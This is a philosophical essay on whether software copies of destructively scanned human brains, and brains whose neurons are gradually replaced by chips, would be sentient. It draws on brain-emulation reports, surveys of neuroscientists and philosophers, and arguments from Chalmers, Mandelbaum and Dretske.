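# Sentience in minds copied from destroyed brains, and in simple or incomplete brains

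## What sentience means and what a copied brain would be

Sentience is the capacity to have experiences that feel good or bad. Almost nobody doubts that adult humans are sentient, and few people doubt for long that dogs or rats are. People disagree about insects, human foetuses, and the small pieces of brain tissue that biologists grow in dishes. They also disagree about whether a computer copy of a particular brain, made from a scan that destroyed the original, would be sentient, though no such copy exists yet.

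Suppose a dying woman donates her brain to be copied. Technicians preserve its structure with chemicals, cut it into sections a few tens of nanometres thick and image every section with an electron microscope. Software traces each cell from one section to the next, and people correct its mistakes. Engineers then write a program with a counterpart for every traced cell and connect it to a simulated body and a loudspeaker. When they run it, the loudspeaker produces the words "My back hurts, please stop."

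Laboratories already carry out the early steps, but the last steps are imaginary. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) describes the early steps as the usual route to a synapse-by-synapse map, though the largest human sample it lists is about one cubic millimetre of cortex. That sample holds roughly 16,000 identified cells, and people had fully checked 104 of its neurons.

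Arguments about this case usually run four questions together:

1. Does the program feel anything?
2. Is it the same person as the woman?
3. If it feels, how much does it feel?
4. What do the people running it owe it?

Whether a copy is sentient and whether it is the same person as the original are separate questions. If the engineers start the program on two machines, both copies will say they are the woman, and on most views of identity they can't both be right. That is no reason to think that neither feels pain, because a new person with someone else's childhood memories could still be in pain.

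How much a simulated brain feels is a separate question from whether it feels at all. A forum post, *an ethical puzzle about brain emulation*, describes a hypothetical simulation of a man's scanned brain that undergoes the same ten seconds of torture repeatedly. Someone could be certain that the simulation suffers and still not know whether the hundredth run adds any suffering to the first.

We can say how we should treat the program without knowing whether it feels. Anders Sandberg, who set out the field's moral problems in *Ethics of brain emulations* (2014), told Live Science in *Uploading the Mind* that people will probably never agree on whether software can suffer. He would treat emulated animals as if they might be as sentient as the real ones, which could mean giving them virtual painkillers.

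### Feeling, experience and mere reaction

Phenomenal consciousness is broader than sentience. It means having any experience at all, whether pleasant, unpleasant or neutral, so it includes looking at a grey wall with complete indifference. In the philosopher Thomas Nagel's phrase, there is "something it's like" to be in such a state, whereas there is nothing it's like to make red blood cells in your bone marrow.

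Birch (2024), in *The Edge of Sentience*, reserves "sentience" for experiences with valence, meaning those that feel good or bad. He reports a speculation by Simona Ginsburg and Eva Jablonka that the earliest nervous systems produced experience without content, something like static on a television screen. An animal with only this kind of experience would be phenomenally conscious, but it would be sentient only if the experience also felt good or bad.

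Reacting to a stimulus requires much less than either. A Venus flytrap closes on a fly, but hardly anyone thinks it feels the fly. Nociception, the detection of harmful stimuli by nerve cells, can also happen without felt pain. Some definitions of sentience blur the line between reacting and feeling. In 2022, a team that had trained a dish of neurons to play the video game Pong announced that the neurons showed sentience, which it defined as an adaptive response to sensory input. Birch objects that nearly every living cell would meet this definition, including the cells of a brain-dead person.

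Pain has a sensory side, which places an injury in the foot or the back, and an affective side, which is its awfulness. Birch illustrates the difference with two imaginary drugs. A drug that removed all sense of where the injury is but left the awfulness would be useless as a painkiller, while one that removed the awfulness but left the sense of location might be very useful. So an engineer who found the counterpart of an injury signal in the copied brain would have found the sensory side of pain, which matters less than the affective side.

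Finding the affective half might not settle whether the program is sentient either. Philosophers disagree about whether valence is a raw quality of experience, a way of representing something as good or bad for oneself, or a kind of inner command ("less of this!"). Peter Carruthers, who defends the representational account, allows that valence can be unconscious. If he's right, the program could contain a "this is bad for me" signal that nobody feels.

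### What makes a copy an emulation

A whole brain emulation is a computer system that reproduces the causal workings of a particular brain in enough detail to behave as that brain would. Zanichelli and colleagues contrast this with a simulation, which only has to match the brain's outputs. Their example is a language model trained on somebody's diary. It may imitate the writer's style well, but if you ask it about a childhood event the diary never mentions, it will probably make something up. An emulation would find the stored memory, or report that there wasn't one.

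A diary model might output "My back hurts" through the loudspeaker because the woman often wrote it. An emulation would produce the sentence through counterparts of the circuits that used to make her say it, which is much more worrying.

A connectome is a map of the neurons in a nervous system and the connections between them. An emulation needs much more than this map. Electron microscopy shows which cells connect but reveals little about the receptors, transmitters and ion channels that determine how strongly a connection acts. A simulation built from the map, with most of the rest guessed or left out, is a connectome model. The existing whole-brain models of fruit flies are of this kind. Zanichelli and colleagues deliberately leave questions of consciousness out of their report. They call an emulation faithful if its predictions match a biological brain, which does not mean that it feels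 what the brain felt.

The substrate is the material in which a process is carried out, such as living tissue or silicon. People often frame the whole dispute as whether the substrate matters, which Birch has come to think is too simple. A brain is organised at many scales, from communication between large regions down to the processes inside a single neuron, and any change of material will disturb the small-scale organisation. A person can therefore doubt that the program feels without believing that carbon is special, because they may suspect that the engineers left out something that happens inside cells.

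### The parts of the brain

A neuron is a cell that collects signals from other cells and sends a brief electrical pulse along a fibre when enough signals arrive close together. At a junction called a synapse, the pulse usually releases a chemical that makes the next neuron more or less likely to send its own pulse. Much of learning consists of synapses growing stronger or weaker, so a map of them looks like a promising record of a person.

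The cortex is the folded outer sheet of the brain, and it handles much of perception, planning and speech. The thalamus, a pair of egg-shaped structures near the centre, passes most sensory signals up to the cortex and receives many signals back from it. The brainstem joins the brain to the spinal cord. It keeps the heart and lungs working and shifts the brain between sleep and waking. Its top part, the midbrain, helps to turn the body towards some things and away from others.

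According to *Consciousness science* (Cleeremans, Mudrik and Seth, 2025), it is well established that the cortex and thalamus together are strongly involved in the consciousness of humans and other mammals. The cerebellum is not strongly involved, even though it has many more neurons, so the number of neurons is a poor guide to whether something feels.

The brainstem's role is more contentious. It may only switch experience on, as a power supply does for a screen, or some of the experience may take place there. Birch takes the second possibility seriously enough to propose a rule for laboratory-grown brain tissue. Under this rule, people should treat the tissue as possibly sentient if it has a working brainstem, or an artificial equivalent, that regulates arousal and produces cycles of sleep and waking. An engineer who copied only the cortex and thalamus to save money would be assuming that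 no experience takes place in the brainstem.

### Four meanings of "partly sentient"

People who call a being "partly sentient" or "a bit sentient" may mean that it has a low probability of feeling anything. That probability doesn't measure how strong its feelings would be, as Kate Bainbridge's case, which Birch retells, shows. At 26 she had an inflammation of the brain and spinal cord that left her unresponsive for about five months, and her clinicians presumed she was unconscious. When she could communicate again, she described how frightening the treatment had been, above all the suction through her mouth, and how she had tried to hold her breath to escape the pain. A visitor at her bedside might have put the chance that she felt anything at five per cent, but her pain would have been no weaker for that.

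They may instead mean weaker feeling. A patient on a moderate dose of morphine often says that the wound still hurts, but less. This patient clearly still feels something, but less intensely.

Or they may mean fewer kinds of feeling. The little evidence available suggests that sharks have nociceptors only in the head. Birch speculates that a badly injured shark might feel something like what people with sepsis describe, a sense that everything is going terribly wrong, without feeling it in any particular part of the body. Such a shark would lack a whole family of human pains, but what it did feel might be just as intense. This is a reason to be wary of ranking beings on a single scale of sentience. Cleeremans, Mudrik and Seth report an ongoing dispute over whether even the level of consciousness comes in degrees or needs several dimensions to describe it.

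The oddest meaning is a borderline case, in which it is neither definitely true nor definitely false that experience is present. Someone waking from general anaesthesia may be in this state for a few seconds, just as a man losing his hair goes through a stage when he is neither definitely bald nor definitely not bald. Being unsure whether you heard a faint sound is not a borderline case, because you are definitely experiencing something as you wonder. Philosophers disagree about whether borderline experience is possible, and the dispute becomes pressing when the developing human brain is considered.

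More evidence can raise or lower a low probability, but it can't settle a true borderline case, where the question would have no answer even if we knew every fact. More than one of the meanings can also apply at once. A rough copy of a brain might have a small chance of feeling anything, and if it did feel, it might feel faintly and in only a few ways.

### What the main theories would look for

Cleeremans, Mudrik and Seth cite a recent survey that found more than 200 approaches to explaining consciousness. Most views about copied brains fall into five positions.

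Functionalism is the view that the right functional organisation, meaning the pattern of causes and effects among a system's parts, is enough for experience, whatever the parts are made of. A functionalist would check whether the program reproduces the woman's pattern at the right level of detail and, if it does, would expect the program to feel pain. Biological naturalism is the view that experience depends on properties of living systems that a computer simulation does not reproduce. A biological naturalist would look for something like metabolism in the running machine, find none, and conclude that nobody feels the pain described over the loudspeaker. Integrated information theory (IIT) identifies experience with a physical system's causal power over itself, measured by a quantity called phi. Its supporters would examine the chips and wiring instead of the program, because the theory implies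 that the same program could run on one machine that has experience and another that has almost none. Global workspace theory holds that a content becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it to many specialised processes at once. A workspace theorist would check whether the signal about the back ever reached memory, planning and speech together. The midbrain view holds that structures at the top of the brainstem are enough for basic feeling, with the cortex adding detail. Its defenders would ask whether the scan included the midbrain and whether the program reproduces what it does, and they would treat gaps in the copied cortex as only weak evidence that the program feels nothing.

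Some of these positions are compatible. In global workspace theory, sentience depends on a particular kind of organisation, while functionalism is the view that the right organisation would suffice in any material, and many people hold both. In *From cacophony to hierarchy*, Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026) sort the theories by the level of description that is decisive in each. The levels are outward behaviour, computation, physical causal structure, and the living organism and its surroundings, with any requirement for a particular material treated as an extra condition. A good emulation would match the woman in behaviour and computation by design, so most of the disagreement about it would concern the other levels, and talking with the program could not settle that disagreement.

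### Why self-report counts for so much

The science of consciousness relies heavily on people saying what they experience. In a typical experiment, volunteers look at pictures flashed so briefly that they see only some of them, and then say which ones they saw. The researchers use these answers to sort the trials into seen and unseen, and compare brain activity between the two groups.

We trust these answers because each of us knows from our own case that when we say "it hurts", we usually feel pain. Other adults have the same kind of brain and learned the words in a similar way, so the best explanation of what they say is that they feel pain too.

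Other measures depend indirectly on what people report. Marcello Massimini and colleagues send a magnetic pulse into the cortex and measure how complex the electrical response is. Cleeremans, Mudrik and Seth consider this method promising for finding consciousness in unresponsive patients. But researchers learned what a high or low score means largely by testing people who could say, at the time or afterwards, whether they had been experiencing anything. No one knows what a score would mean in a brain that is organized differently.

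Flies, foetuses, dishes of brain tissue and children born without most of the cortex can't tell anyone what they feel, and Bainbridge could do so only once she had recovered enough to use a keyboard. In such cases observers have to argue from behaviour and anatomy, and the argument becomes less reliable the less the being resembles a talking adult.

The copied human brain has the opposite problem, since it would talk as fluently as the woman did. The functionalist and the biological naturalist both predict that it would say the sentence about the back, because both accept that the program reproduces the causes of her speech. The sentence therefore can't favour either view. It would still be stronger evidence of pain than the same words from a language model, which can draw on a vast store of human descriptions of feeling. If the engineers built the program from the scan alone, borrowing from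 other people's words is no longer a plausible explanation of what it says. The remaining alternative to real pain is that the program reproduces everything that made the woman complain but feels nothing.

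## A human brain preserved, scanned to destruction and run as software

The dying woman's brain starts to break down as soon as her blood stops flowing, so the technicians would have to work quickly. For *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis*, McKenzie, Cerullo and colleagues (2025) surveyed 22 people who work in biostasis, the preservation of people in the hope of reviving them one day. They asked when decay would make it impossible to trace 95 per cent of the synapses to their cells, assuming the brain is cooled within minutes. Most respondents thought the chance that this had happened would reach 50 per cent between a few hours and a few days after the heart stops.

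### From the bedside to the running program

Technicians fix the brain by pumping aldehydes through its blood vessels, which bind proteins to one another and hold the tissue in place. One method, aldehyde-stabilised cryopreservation, then adds a kind of antifreeze and stores the brain at a very low temperature. According to *What are memories made of?* (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, 2025), this method preserves the connections between neurons and the shapes and positions of the supporting cells called glia. It probably also keeps the proteins, fats and nucleic acids roughly where they were. But all activity stops, and the differences in charge and chemical concentration across the cell membranes dissipate. Researchers have preserved the wiring of whole animal brains this way, but as of mid-2025 nobody had demonstrated the same in human brains.

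Long-term memory and personality can probably survive the loss of the brain's activity. Surgeons sometimes cool a patient and stop the circulation until the brain's electrical activity stops, and these patients wake with both largely intact. *Structural brain preservation*, a 2024 review led by Andrew McKenzie, treats this as evidence that stable structures hold both. Short-term memory is more likely to depend on activity that fixation ends, so a good copy of the woman might remember her wedding but not the last conversation at her bedside.

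Slicing comes next and makes the destruction final. A human brain is about 167 millimetres long, so slices 30 nanometres thick would number more than five million. Identifying synapses properly requires images that resolve details of ten to twenty nanometres. Zanichelli and colleagues cite an estimate that imaging a whole human brain within a decade would take about 30,000 electron microscopes running in parallel. At a resolution of ten nanometres, the images would fill at least two billion terabytes. Images of the cubic millimetre of human cortex that researchers have scanned, about 0.00007 per cent of a brain, filled 1,400 terabytes.

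Then software traces the cells and people correct the tracing. In the human sample, experts spent more than three and a half hours on each neuron they corrected. At that rate the brain's 86 billion neurons would take about 300 billion hours, or a year's full-time work for 150 million people. Newer tracing software makes far fewer mistakes, so correction would take less time, but as of late 2025 nobody had finished even a mouse brain.

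The engineers now have the woman's wiring, but they still know little about the chemistry of each synapse or about the ion channels, the tiny gates in the membrane that control when a neuron fires. The size of a synapse is a rough clue to its strength. Gap junctions, the direct electrical links between some neurons, are also hard to see with electron microscopy because the gap is only about two nanometres wide. Another technique, expansion microscopy, swells the tissue so that researchers can see synapses with ordinary light microscopes and label particular proteins. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that researchers can currently label about twenty proteins in one piece of tissue.

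Another gap is neuromodulators, chemicals such as serotonin and dopamine that alter how whole populations of neurons behave, often over minutes or hours. Studies of the mouse brain have found between 500 and 850 peptides, roughly half of them classical signalling peptides, but existing sensors can track only a handful. Glia do appear in the images, but nobody knows how much of their activity a faithful copy would need to reproduce.

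The engineers could fill some of these gaps by recording the woman's neurons while she was alive. But the best probes in human patients have picked up only about a hundred neurons at a time, for ten or twenty minutes during brain surgery, so the engineers would mostly have to use typical values from other people's cells. Quite different settings of a circuit can produce the same activity, so a simulated circuit can match every recording and still work differently from hers, and the engineers might never notice.

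Running the software is the step closest to current technology. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a simulation with 86 billion model neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses, which ran 65 to 119 times slower than real time on a cluster of 14,012 graphics processors. The network is the size of a human brain, but its builders estimated the connections from brain scans that resolve blocks of tissue three millimetres across, so it doesn't copy any individual's wiring.

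### How much neuroscientists think the record holds

Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues asked 312 neuroscientists whether a preserved brain would contain enough to rebuild an animal's memories. Of these, 33 specialised in how brains store memories, and 279 had presented work at a computational neuroscience conference. The response rate was 12 per cent among the specialists and 7 per cent among the conference presenters. Two of the three authors work for organisations that promote or provide brain preservation, although the invitation did not mention it.

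About 70 per cent of respondents agreed that long-term memory consists mainly of lasting changes in connections and their strengths, "rather than in molecular or subcellular details". They were much less sure that memories could be decoded from a preserved brain. When asked how likely a well-preserved brain was to "retain sufficient information to theoretically decode at least some long-term memories", they gave a median answer of 41 per cent, but they were split, with answers clustered around 10 and 75 per cent.

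The survey's respondents also estimated the chance that someone could in theory build an emulation that reproduced the original animal's long-term memory behaviour. The median estimate was 40 per cent if the builders had the animal's preserved brain and recordings only from other members of its species, and 62 per cent if they also had recordings from the same animal. The median respondent expected the first human emulation around 2125.

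These questions all concern memory and behaviour, so a respondent could answer 100 per cent to every one and still think the emulation would feel nothing.

### Mandelbaum's case against emulation

Eric Mandelbaum thinks that emulation would fail if it left out the brain's chemistry. In *Everything and More* (2022), he starts from the reason people find emulation attractive, which is that engineers could copy a brain without understanding it, just by reproducing its parts and connections. This works only if they can stop at some manageable level of detail, and most enthusiasts have in mind the wiring.

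But the wiring alone leaves out too much to determine all of a person's psychology. Even in the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has about 300 neurons, every neuron and synapse is subject to neuromodulation. A modulator can switch a neuron from steady firing to bursts, or silence a whole circuit. Hormones such as testosterone and cortisol also change behaviour, and no wiring diagram includes them. A sedative can change someone's psychological state within minutes, making them tranquil, probably without altering a single connection.

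Mandelbaum then gives defenders of emulation two options. They can accept biological naturalism, in which case no computer copy will be conscious, or they can remain functionalists and say that the functions that matter lie below the level of the neuron. In the second case, engineers may have to record molecules one by one, which would make the project infeasible. He adds that desire and motivation seem to involve feeling, so an upload without feelings might have no desires and never do anything.

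The best reply is that the facts about chemistry are true but don't count against emulation. In *Mind Uploading* (2014), Chalmers imagines a copy with a counterpart for every neuron and for every smaller or non-neural component that matters. A program can have a variable for serotonin as easily as one for voltage. If that variable changes the simulated neurons as serotonin changes real ones, the program has captured what serotonin does. Mandelbaum's examples therefore show that a connectome model isn't an emulation, which people who distinguish the two already accept.

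A copy could also include much more than the wiring without including every molecule. It doesn't need the woman's serotonin level at the moment of death, since that level changed every day of her life and she stayed the same person. It needs the receptors and the rules by which they act, which are stable enough for fixation to preserve, at least in principle. Most of the neuroscientists whom Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues surveyed thought that atomic detail was irrelevant to memory. The argument about motivation seems to me the weakest part of the case. A copy that did nothing would be inaccurate, and the engineers would notice. An accurate copy would reproduce everything that made the woman get up and look for her painkillers, so it would look for painkillers in its simulated world, whether or not anyone felt anything.

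Mandelbaum's argument is stronger on timing. He quotes Anders Sandberg's estimate of a 50% chance of emulation by 2064. If much of the brain's processing happens below the level of the neuron, that date looks early, and the neuroscientists' median for a human is about sixty years later. His argument also bears on sentience, though he doesn't dwell on this. People take drugs that act on neuromodulators to change their moods and their pain. A copy that kept the wiring but guessed the chemistry might recall every address the woman ever lived at and still get wrong how bad anything felt to her.

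### Why the destruction matters more to survival

Nothing so far depends on the scan destroying the brain. Suppose a future scanner could read every detail of the woman's brain without harming her, and the engineers started exactly the same program while she watched. If she died an hour later, it would be very strange for pain in the program to begin or stop at that moment, because the program would be doing the same thing before and after her death.

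Whether she has survived is a different question, because it concerns how the program relates to an earlier person, and the answer may depend on what happened to her in the meantime. Chalmers gives the example of a molecule-for-molecule duplicate of himself. It would have the same kinds of experience as he does, since its brain has the same organisation, but if someone killed him and spared the duplicate, he would still be dead. Two beings can therefore match in everything that produces experience and still be different people.

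On most theories of consciousness, whether a system is conscious depends on its present properties. A workspace theorist asks what the system is broadcasting now, a supporter of integrated information theory asks what causal power its hardware has now, and a biological naturalist asks whether it is alive now. None of them needs to know whether the system was copied from a destroyed brain.

Destroying the brain matters indirectly, because it limits what anyone can find out. While the woman is alive, engineers can prick her finger and check whether the program responds as she does. Once her brain is destroyed, they have only the recordings they already made, and if they guessed a value wrongly, they can't go back to the brain to correct it.

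Whether the program feels and whether it is the woman are separate questions, so there are four possible outcomes. If it feels and is the woman, she has woken up in pain, and the engineers should treat her like a patient waking from an operation. If it feels but is somebody else, the woman is dead and the engineers have made a new person who wrongly believes she has lived for eighty years. The pain is equally urgent in both cases, but they differ in who owns the woman's house, whether her husband is a widower, and whether a technician who began the fixation before her heart stopped has killed her or moved her into software.

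If the program neither feels nor is the woman, it is a detailed record of her. In the remaining outcome, the program is the woman but feels nothing, which Chalmers calls a "zombified existence". Though this sounds like a contradiction, someone could believe it if they thought that a person continues wherever her memories and character do, and that only living tissue can feel. The woman would then have survived without having any experiences, much as a permanently unconscious patient survives on the view that people are living organisms.

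Running two copies shows even more clearly that whether a copy is in pain and whether it is the woman are separate questions. Suppose one machine simulates an injured back and the other a healthy one. If such programs feel at all, the first copy is in pain and the second isn't, and we can say so without deciding which of them is the woman. At most one can strictly be her, since only one is in pain. On some views of identity, switching off the healthy copy could make the injured copy the woman, as her only remaining successor, but it wouldn't relieve any pain that copy felt.

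People who favour uploading disagree about whether deleting a copy would be killing. McKenzie and colleagues report that some regard every copy as a distinct person from the moment it branches off, so that ending it is a death. Others think that a person consists mainly of memories, and that deleting a copy can be acceptable if the memories continue elsewhere. The second group seems to me to overlook sentience. If a copy spends its last hour in agony, it has still suffered, even if its memories are saved elsewhere.

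### Chalmers's two arguments about survival

Chalmers gives one argument that destructive uploading is death and one that it is survival, and he isn't sure which is right.

The pessimistic argument begins with a scan that leaves Dave unharmed. Afterward there are two people, BioDave, who has Dave's body, and DigiDave, who runs on a computer. It seems natural to say that BioDave is Dave, with the same job and friends, and that DigiDave is a copy. But if DigiDave isn't Dave when the body survives, it is hard to see how destroying the body could make him Dave. So in destructive uploading, Dave dies and a copy replaces him.

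An optimist could reply with a closest-continuer theory, on which a person survives as whichever later being has the best claim to be that person. Dave would then survive as DigiDave only if BioDave is gone. A drawback of this theory is that your survival can depend on what happens to somebody else. Chalmers thinks that the optimist does better to treat the case as fission, in which one person splits into two. Derek Parfit argued that in such cases the original might be identical to neither successor and still have, with each of them, everything that matters in survival. Dave could then look forward to DigiDave's life much as he looks forward to his own next week, although it would remain unclear which successor should own his property.

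The optimistic argument starts from a gradual upload, in which silicon replaces Dave's brain bit by bit while he stays awake. If he survives this when it takes years, it is hard to see why he wouldn't survive it when it takes hours, minutes or seconds. Uploading the whole brain at once is the limit of this series, so perhaps he survives that too.

Chalmers thinks the pessimist's best reply is that the intermediate stages of gradual replacement preserve identity. If you replace a ship's planks one at a time, you plausibly still have the same ship, but a duplicate built from fresh timber is arguably a new one, however quickly you could have replaced the planks.

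This reply is stronger against the procedure described here than against the one in Chalmers's argument. His series ends with an instant swap, whereas the woman's brain spends months or years as a block of fixed tissue, and then as slices and files, before anything runs. The gap alone may not matter, since surgical patients regain consciousness after their brains have been electrically silent. But those patients still have their original brains when they wake. Chalmers leans towards optimism but says he would still hesitate before a destructive upload, which seems about right to me.

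Philosophers as a group are more pessimistic than he is. The 2009 PhilPapers survey of professional philosophers had 931 respondents, and its closest question was about a teletransporter that destroys you and builds a duplicate from new matter. Chalmers reports that 38 per cent accepted or leaned towards survival and 31 per cent towards death. McKenzie and colleagues note that in the 2020 survey more favoured death (40 per cent) than survival (35 per cent). That survey, which David Bourget and Chalmers ran with 1,785 respondents, also included a question on "mind uploading (brain replaced by digital emulation)". A little over half of those who answered it chose death, and a little over a quarter chose survival.

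The uploading question doesn't distinguish between the outcomes set out above. Someone might choose "death" because they think the program would feel nothing, or because they think it would have feelings but be somebody else. The teletransporter builds an ordinary living brain, so hardly anyone should doubt that the person who steps out can feel. Philosophers are still split almost evenly on that case, which suggests that much of the pessimism about uploading is about identity.

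People who work in brain preservation see it differently. McKenzie and colleagues asked 46 practitioners what they thought of whole brain emulation, done as well as possible, as a revival option for themselves, and 22 replied. Thirteen mostly or fully expected that it "would be revival and allow for continuity of experience", and three more leaned that way. Five leaned against this view or rejected it, and one was unsure. McKenzie and colleagues point out that people who choose this work are likely to be optimists, and some of them earn their living from it. The wording also combines revival with experience, so a "no" again leaves it unclear which of the two the person doubts.

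### Swampman, and theories on which history matters

A few philosophers deny that experience depends only on the present. The standard example comes from Donald Davidson's *Knowing One's Own Mind* (1987). Davidson imagines standing in a swamp when lightning strikes a dead tree nearby. It reduces his body to its elements and, by coincidence, turns the tree into his exact physical replica. The replica, Swampman, leaves the swamp, greets Davidson's friends and writes what look like philosophy articles. Davidson argues that Swampman doesn't recognise the friends, because he has never met them, and can't mean anything by the word "house", because he didn't learn the word from houses.

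Fred Dretske extended Davidson's point about thought and meaning to experience in *Naturalizing the Mind* (1995). He held that to have an experience is to represent something. On his view, a brain state represents redness if it has the function of indicating redness, and it gets that function from its history, since evolution kept the mechanism because it indicated such things. Dretske compared Swampman to a car that a storm throws together in a junkyard. The car may have a needle that looks like part of a fuel gauge, but the needle has no function, so it can't misrepresent the fuel level. Swampman's states also have no functions, because he has no evolutionary history, and Dretske accepted that Swampman therefore experiences nothing.

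The woman's copy resembles her because the engineers copied her, whereas Swampman resembles his original by chance. The engineers gave the copy a counterpart for each part of her pain system because she had that part, and she had it because pain had kept her ancestors from walking on broken legs. An unbroken causal chain therefore runs from the evolution of pain to the variable in the program. If functions pass from parent to child when genes are copied, they could plausibly pass through a scan too.

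A strict follower of Dretske might resist, because Dretske distinguished natural functions from those that people assign. A thermometer has the function of indicating temperature only because its makers gave it that function, and nobody thinks it feels warmth. The follower could say that the program's states also have only assigned functions, since engineers put them there for their own purposes. I don't find this convincing, because the engineers didn't decide what the pain variable was for and may not even know which variable it is. They copied a mechanism that already had a function, just as a transplanted kidney already has one before the surgeon moves it. The objection is stronger where the engineers filled a gap with a typical value from other people's cells, although those cells also have an evolutionary history.

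So the copy probably meets even Dretske's requirement for sentience. Destroying the original still makes no difference to whether the copy feels, because a harmless scan would have given the copy the same history.

There is also strong reason to doubt Dretske's view itself, because it implies that Swampman would feel no pain from a broken leg, even if he were screaming and every neuron were in the state that Davidson's would be in. No test could confirm this, since every instrument would give the same result for Swampman and an injured Davidson. Dretske knew that this sounded implausible, but thought that our intuitions about such a freakish case deserved little weight. That may be a fair reply about what Swampman means by "house", but it is much harder to accept about whether he feels pain.

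### What the copy's word would prove

The copy will presumably have views on all this, and the engineers will be tempted to ask for them. But one practitioner surveyed by McKenzie and colleagues pointed out that the copy's answer would reflect the original's attitude to uploading. A faithful copy of an enthusiast would be enthusiastic too, while a copy of someone with reservations would probably be unhappy to learn that it runs as software.

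A faithful copy's complaints about its back raise the same difficulty, since functionalists and biological naturalists both expect them. In terms of probability, what matters is the ratio

P(it says "I feel pain", given that it feels) ÷ P(it says "I feel pain", given that it doesn't).

Evidence should change our beliefs only when the ratio of the two probabilities differs from one. For a faithful copy of a woman with a bad back, both probabilities are close to one, so their ratio is too.

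A change of mind about whether computers can feel would also be weak evidence that the copy feels anything. Suppose the woman had always insisted that no computer could feel, and her copy, on learning that it is software, says, "I was wrong. It still hurts." The living woman would presumably have said the same if someone had falsely convinced her that she was a copy, because she would have noticed the pain in her back and concluded that copies can feel. A faithful copy would go through the same steps whether or not it felt any pain.

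The copy also couldn't notice that its feelings had gone. Noticing would mean forming a belief about the loss, and that belief would have to change what the program did next. The program would then no longer behave as the woman's brain would have. So if the engineers succeeded, the copy was certain to report that its feelings were intact, whether or not it had any.

The copy's reports are still a useful check on the engineering. If it complains that food has no taste, or says it knows its back is injured but doesn't mind, the engineers have probably lost something in the scan, and the report gives them a clue about where to look. If it talks like the woman for months and remembers things that nobody told the engineers, the scan probably worked. A functionalist should then become more confident that the copy feels pain, because on that view a successful scan is most of what feeling requires.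 A biological naturalist can accept that the scan worked and still be just as doubtful that the copy feels pain.

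## A brain whose neurons are replaced one at a time

Suppose the woman had chosen surgery instead of a scan. While she is awake and her back hurts, surgeons replace her neurons one at a time with silicon chips, each of which responds to every signal as the original neuron would have. She talks throughout and keeps saying that her back hurts, even when no living neurons remain. If the finished brain feels nothing, her pain must have disappeared at some point during the operation while she was still reporting it.

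In *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, Chalmers (1995) based the best-known argument for functionalism about experience on thought experiments like this one, in which a brain's neurons are replaced one at a time. "Qualia" are the felt qualities of experience, such as the look of red or the awfulness of a headache.

### The argument step by step

Chalmers describes a system's functional organisation by listing its components, the states each can be in, and the rules by which those states depend on one another and on the inputs. The list must be detailed enough to determine everything the system is disposed to do. He thinks the level of single neurons is probably detailed enough for a brain.

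His conclusion, which he calls the principle of organisational invariance, is that any two systems with the same organisation at this level of detail, and in corresponding states, have the same experiences. He argues for it by assuming the opposite:

1. Suppose a silicon system could share a person's organisation and feel nothing.
2. Then we can imagine a series of systems between the person and the silicon system, each with a few more chips than the last and all with the same organisation.
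3. Somewhere along the series experience disappears, either suddenly or by fading.
4. A sudden disappearance is very unlikely, because the loss of one neuron would have to wipe out a rich experience.
5. Fading is very unlikely too, because the systems in the middle would be conscious and rational but badly wrong about what they were feeling.
6. So the silicon system probably does feel something.

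Chalmers accepts that an unfeeling duplicate is logically possible. He argues only that the laws of nature in our world probably rule it out.

*Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice* (2026) presents a cruder version of the argument, reasoning by induction that since replacing one neuron makes a negligible difference, replacing all of them makes none. The same reasoning would prove that a man never goes bald, since losing one hair never makes anyone bald. Chalmers doesn't rely on this induction. He allows that each chip might dim experience slightly, but objects to what we would then have to believe about the person halfway through.

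### One hundred steps

The woman's operation could have a hundred steps, each replacing one per cent of her neurons, or about 860 million. Before the operation, she correctly rates her pain as seven out of ten. The surgeons ask her to rate it again after each step, and she gives the same answer every time, because the chips preserve her brain's organisation and her back is no better.

The pain she actually feels could run in four ways:

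| Course of the pain | Step 10 | Step 50 | Step 90 | Her "seven" at step 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 7 | 7 | 7 | True |
| Sudden loss at step 63 | 7 | 7 | 0 | True, though the same answer is false from step 63 |
| Even fading | 6.3 | 3.5 | 0.7 | False, since she feels half of what she reports |
| Borderline from step 30 to step 70 | 7 | Neither definitely 7 nor definitely 0 | 0 | Neither definitely true nor definitely false |

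A functionalist expects the constant course, on which her reports are accurate from beginning to end.

Someone who believes the pain would disappear suddenly has no trouble with step 50 but has to explain step 63. Losing all the pain in that step may not sound absurd, since it replaces 860 million neurons, but the surgeons could replace them one at a time. A single cell would then make the difference between serious pain and none, and the surgeons could turn her pain on and off by swapping that cell back and forth. Chalmers points out that no known fundamental law contains a jump like this.

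If the pain fades evenly, the woman at step 50 feels a pain of 3.5 but sincerely judges it to be seven. In Chalmers's version, the halfway person is Joe, who is at a basketball game. Joe praises the bright red and yellow uniforms while seeing something like tepid pink, and complains of a throbbing headache when he has only a twinge. He isn't lying or confused, and he reasons as well as anyone. Experience fades in ordinary life too, as when someone falls asleep, but then the person's abilities fade with it, and they don't keep insisting that they are wide awake.

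The borderline course doesn't appear among Chalmers's options, and it offers a way out that his dilemma misses.

### Switching between two circuits

Even if fading is ruled out, the silicon system might have different experiences from the person. It might see blue where she sees red, and the systems in between might see purples. Unlike Joe, they wouldn't be wrong about how vivid or varied their colours were.

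Chalmers therefore adds the dancing qualia argument. He compares the systems with no chips, ten per cent chips, twenty per cent chips and so on. Ten unnoticeable changes can't add up to the difference between red and blue, so at least one neighbouring pair must differ noticeably. He then imagines building the silicon circuit that distinguishes that pair, putting it in the person's head beside the living circuit that does the same job, and installing a switch between them. Each time someone flips the switch, the person's experience of an apple changes from red to blue or back. Yet the person, who is staring at the apple, notices nothing, because the rest of the brain receives the same signals from either circuit.

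Chalmers finds this even harder to believe than fading. He adds that if experience could change while function stayed the same, it might be changing in all of us now, since the molecules in our brains are always moving and being replaced. We assume it isn't, because we assume we would notice.

The switch can also be used to argue against the idea that silicon feels nothing, but the woman's case shows a gap in that argument. If her pain fades evenly as her neurons are replaced, switching ten per cent of her brain would change her pain by only 0.7 of a point, and she might not notice a change that small even if an ordinary change of dose caused it. Chalmers answers a similar worry about colours by saying that experience is unlikely to depend equally on every part of the brain. If how bad her back feels depends on one small region, switching that region could take her pain from seven to zero.

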